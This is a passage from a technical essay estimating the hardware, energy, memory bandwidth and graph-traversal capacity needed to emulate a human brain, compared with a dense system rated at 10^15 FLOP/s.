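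*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports that the Digital Brain, a simulation of 86 billion neurons, took 65 seconds on 14,012 GPUs to simulate one second of activity when its neurons fired 7 times per second. Running it in real time would take about 910,000 such GPUs. If each is comparable to a V100, a dense system running at 40 per cent of peak throughput would need 25 of them to reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the gap would be a factor of 36,000.

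Both simulations used conductance-based neurons with four types of receptor. These need more arithmetic than the neurons assumed in the figure of 5 × 10¹⁵, so the true utilisation was higher than calculated here. Better programs could also close some of the gap, since neither group was trying to simulate the simplest possible neuron as fast as possible. Still, these runs do not support an effective utilisation as high as 1 per cent.

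### The same comparison in energy

Schöfmann and colleagues derived their figure of 13 nanojoules per synaptic event from a run in which four IPUs used 11,362 joules to simulate 15 minutes of the microcircuit. A human-sized network has 1 to 3 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second. At 13 nanojoules each, these events would take 1.3 to 3.9 megawatts.

A B200 at 40 per cent utilisation performs 0.9 × 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s. It draws about one kilowatt, or nearly two including its share of the server's power, so the dense system needs one or two kilowatts. The gap in power is a factor of roughly 650 to 3,900, similar to the gap in machines at 0.1 per cent utilisation.

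The megawatt figure is probably too low, for several reasons. The simplest is that a brain-sized network has fewer synaptic events per neuron than the microcircuit, about 1,200 to 3,500 per second instead of 12,400, so the energy for updating neurons is spread over fewer events. Scaling the IPU measurement by neurons instead of events gives 14 megawatts, because the microcircuit takes 12.6 joules per simulated second and the brain has 1.1 million times as many neurons. Leaving aside the other problems, the right figure is probably between the two.

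The Digital Brain's timings also suggest that much of the work doesn't depend on spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it ran 65 times slower than real time at 7 spikes per second and 118.8 times slower at 30. The firing rate rose more than fourfold, but the run time less than doubled. If run time rises linearly with firing rate, about 49 of the 65 seconds needed to simulate one second at the lower rate would remain even if no neuron fired.

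Long-range communication would add to the energy per event. The microcircuit ran about a third slower on eight IPUs than on four, so if each chip drew the same power, the energy per event rose almost threefold. That increase came with only four more chips, whereas 100 trillion synapses would fill about 1.3 million IPUs at the microcircuit's density of four IPUs per 300 million synapses.

Those chips would also draw power while idle, though less than when working. Each IPU drew about 72 watts during the benchmark, so 1.3 million of them would draw 96 megawatts at full power. The estimate of 1.3 to 3.9 megawatts assumes that the emulation either runs about 20 times faster than real time or uses no energy between bursts of work.

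Finally, the 13 nanojoules cover only the chips. At neuroAIx's 48 nanojoules, which cover whole circuit boards, the range becomes 4.8 to 14 megawatts.

The Digital Brain, a full-scale simulation, used roughly 270 megajoules per simulated second, or 800 nanojoules per synaptic event, if its GPUs drew 300 watts each. Schöfmann and colleagues list 470 nanojoules for the microcircuit on a single V100. For GPUs of that generation, going from one cortical microcircuit to a whole brain seems to have less than doubled the energy per event, which is a much smaller difference than the one between those GPUs and the IPUs.

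### Counting bytes instead of FLOP

Some people who compare brains with computers think memory bandwidth is a better measure than arithmetic. Jake Cannell, who writes about AI hardware and the brain, estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ simple operations per second, one for each spike that reaches a synapse. A single A100 GPU, which draws about 250 watts, is rated at over 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so by operation count it seems to have ten times the brain's capacity. But Cannell argues that GPUs can do 100 to 1,000 operations in the time they take to fetch one number from memory, which makes them good at multiplying matrices and poor at the sparse calculations a brain performs.

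Spike delivery moves at least 15 bytes per event, so 10¹⁴ events per second require at least 1.5 × 10¹⁵ bytes per second. An A100 can move about 2 × 10¹² bytes per second, so spike delivery alone would take about 750 A100s. If each event needed only a one-byte weight, it would still take about 50.

Neuron updates account for more of the whole emulation's memory traffic than spikes do. At 24 bytes per update, 8.6 × 10¹⁴ updates per second move 2.1 × 10¹⁶ bytes per second. Including spikes, the total is 2.2 to 2.5 × 10¹⁶ bytes per second, which would use the full memory bandwidth of about 2,800 to 3,100 B200s.

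Memory capacity requires even more chips. At 7 bytes each, 100 trillion synapses take up 0.7 petabytes, and the ring buffers add about 0.02. At 180 gigabytes per B200, that fills 4,000 chips. Existing simulations have run into the same limit. In the Digital Brain, memory size largely determined how many neurons went on each GPU. Feng and colleagues needed at least 4,608 nodes of LineShine just to fit CerebroSim's whole-brain network in memory. Those nodes have a combined rating of 5.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 110 times the arithmetic speed in the emulation estimate.

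*Digital Twin Brain* (2023), another paper on the Digital Brain, also names memory size as a bottleneck. An emulation that learns would have to store extra information about each synapse.

Bytes per second is also an incomplete measure. It treats scattered and orderly reads alike, although scattered reads can leave most of each block a chip fetches unused. It leaves out the links between chips. It also makes a dense network appear to need almost no hardware, because such a network moves few bytes for the arithmetic it does. A fair estimate requires calculating the number of chips needed for arithmetic, bandwidth and memory capacity separately, then taking the largest.

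In a 2023 talk for the Foresight Institute, Michael Andregg, the founder of the optical-computing company Fathom Radiant, made a similar split between memory, processors and the links between them. He said that estimates for brain emulation often overlook communication, and put the price of networking equipment at ten dollars per gigabit per second. If every synaptic event required its own 4-byte message, 10¹⁴ events per second would need 3.2 million gigabits per second, which would cost $32 million at that price. Bundling the spikes that go to the same chip would reduce the cost. Sending messages as short as CerebroSim's separately would use only about 4 per cent of a link's bandwidth and raise the cost to over $700 million.

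### Traversed edges per second

AI Impacts proposed traversed edges per second (TEPS) as a measure that includes communication. It comes from Graph500, a benchmark that supercomputer designers use to test how fast a machine can follow connections in a large network. The program starts at one point, finds all its neighbours, then all their neighbours, and so on until it has reached every point it can. The score is the number of connections, or edges, in the part of the network it covered, divided by the time taken.

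AI Impacts estimated the brain's traversed edges per second (TEPS) by counting each spike crossing a synapse as one traversed edge. They multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, which gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. When they published this in 2015, the fastest machine on the Graph500 list, the IBM supercomputer Sequoia, reached 0.23 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, near the bottom of that range. In November 2025, a cluster of 8,192 H100 GPUs topped the list with 4.1 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

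That works out at 5 × 10¹⁰ TEPS per H100, so 1 to 3 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second would take about 2,000 to 6,000 H100s. The estimates from memory bandwidth and capacity, which were for newer chips, were also in the thousands. Five H100s would be enough if the estimate were based only on their rated arithmetic speed.

The agreement is encouraging, but a Graph500 search is easier than a spiking simulation in several ways. The record run searched a network with 35 trillion edges in less than a tenth of a second, and such a search takes only a few rounds of communication. A real-time emulation must complete 10,000 time steps per second, although signal delays let it overlap some of the communication. A search also doesn't have to add weights, apply delays or update neurons. And the score counts every edge in the area covered, including many that fast programs skip because they lead to points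 already reached.

TEPS has the opposite fault, because it is a poor guide to how fast a machine can run a dense network. Matrix multiplication follows a fixed pattern, so the chip doesn't need to look up connections in memory. The ratio between TEPS and FLOP/s also changes with hardware. AI Impacts converted its estimate at about 500 FLOP/s per TEPS, whereas the 2025 record corresponds to about 20,000 if one uses the H100's 16-bit rating. Using the newer ratio would make the same brain estimate 40 times larger in FLOP/s.

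### Objections to the correction

Skipping work lowers utilisation, which is why the formula includes both the operation count and the utilisation. A program that multiplied the full matrix of 86 billion by 86 billion possible connections at every step could use about 0.36 per cent of a B200's rated speed, several times more than the event-driven program, but it would need about 18 trillion B200s.

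Pairing one program's operation count with another's utilisation is a mistake. Zanichelli and colleagues' 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s includes an update to every synapse at every step. Dividing it by the utilisation of a program that skips those updates would count part of the emulation's computing requirement twice.

In a debate about the brain's efficiency, Cannell argued that utilisation depends on software, and that it makes little sense to judge hardware by how well somebody programs it. A student's first neural network might waste most of a GPU, and people would still quote the GPU's full rating. That rating is reasonable for describing what the chip can do, but anyone working out how many chips to buy for a particular program has to include the waste, at least until a better program exists.

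Simulators and chips may well improve. Few companies have tried to build hardware for emulation, and the IPU's 13 nanojoules are far above any known physical limit. But for chips that keep synapses in external memory, the energy needed to read the data sets a minimum that better arithmetic can't lower. At the 1,300 picojoules per 64 bits that Yan and colleagues use for off-chip memory, reading 7 bytes takes about 1.1 nanojoules. For the whole brain, that comes to 0.11 to 0.34 megawatts, still at least 50 times as much as the dense system. Newer memory uses less energy per bit, and memory beside the arithmetic units could use even less. Better hardware would help the dense system too, so it's unclear how much of the gap would remain.

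The functional anchor may also need correcting for low utilisation. Carlsmith's figure assumes that memory and communication are always sufficient, and it comes from counting spikes at synapses, which describes a sparse program. If the most efficient system that can do the brain's tasks is also sparse, its utilisation could be as low as the emulation's, and the gap would return to about five. Using 40 per cent utilisation assumes that a dense network can do the same tasks with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which nobody has shown.

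A dense system might also need a lot of memory. If it had as many weights as the brain has synapses, 10¹⁴, at one byte each, they would fill about 560 B200s, although one or two could do the arithmetic. The emulation's 4,000 GPUs would then be only seven times as many. The gap widens again when many people use the dense system at once, because 500 users could share the same weights and would need only about one GPU each. Copies of an emulation could share the memory for their synapses as long as none learned, but each copy would still need the bandwidth of about 3,000 GPUs.

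More detailed neurons do much more arithmetic per spike, but Cremonesi and Schürmann found that they also move more data, so they would not close the gap. An emulation with 86 billion of their branched neurons would perform 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s and move 2.7 × 10²¹ bytes per second. It would need over 300 million B200s if it had to fetch all its data at every step.

Replacing each detailed neuron with the seven-layer network that imitates it would take slightly more arithmetic, about 10²¹ FLOP/s, but most of it would be matrix multiplication. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would run on about 1.1 million B200s, roughly 300 times fewer than the detailed neurons would need. That figure excludes the routing of spikes and assumes that neurons of the same shape can share weights. The network would also copy only the neuron's inputs and outputs, so whether the result still counts as an emulation depends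 on how much detail one wants to preserve.
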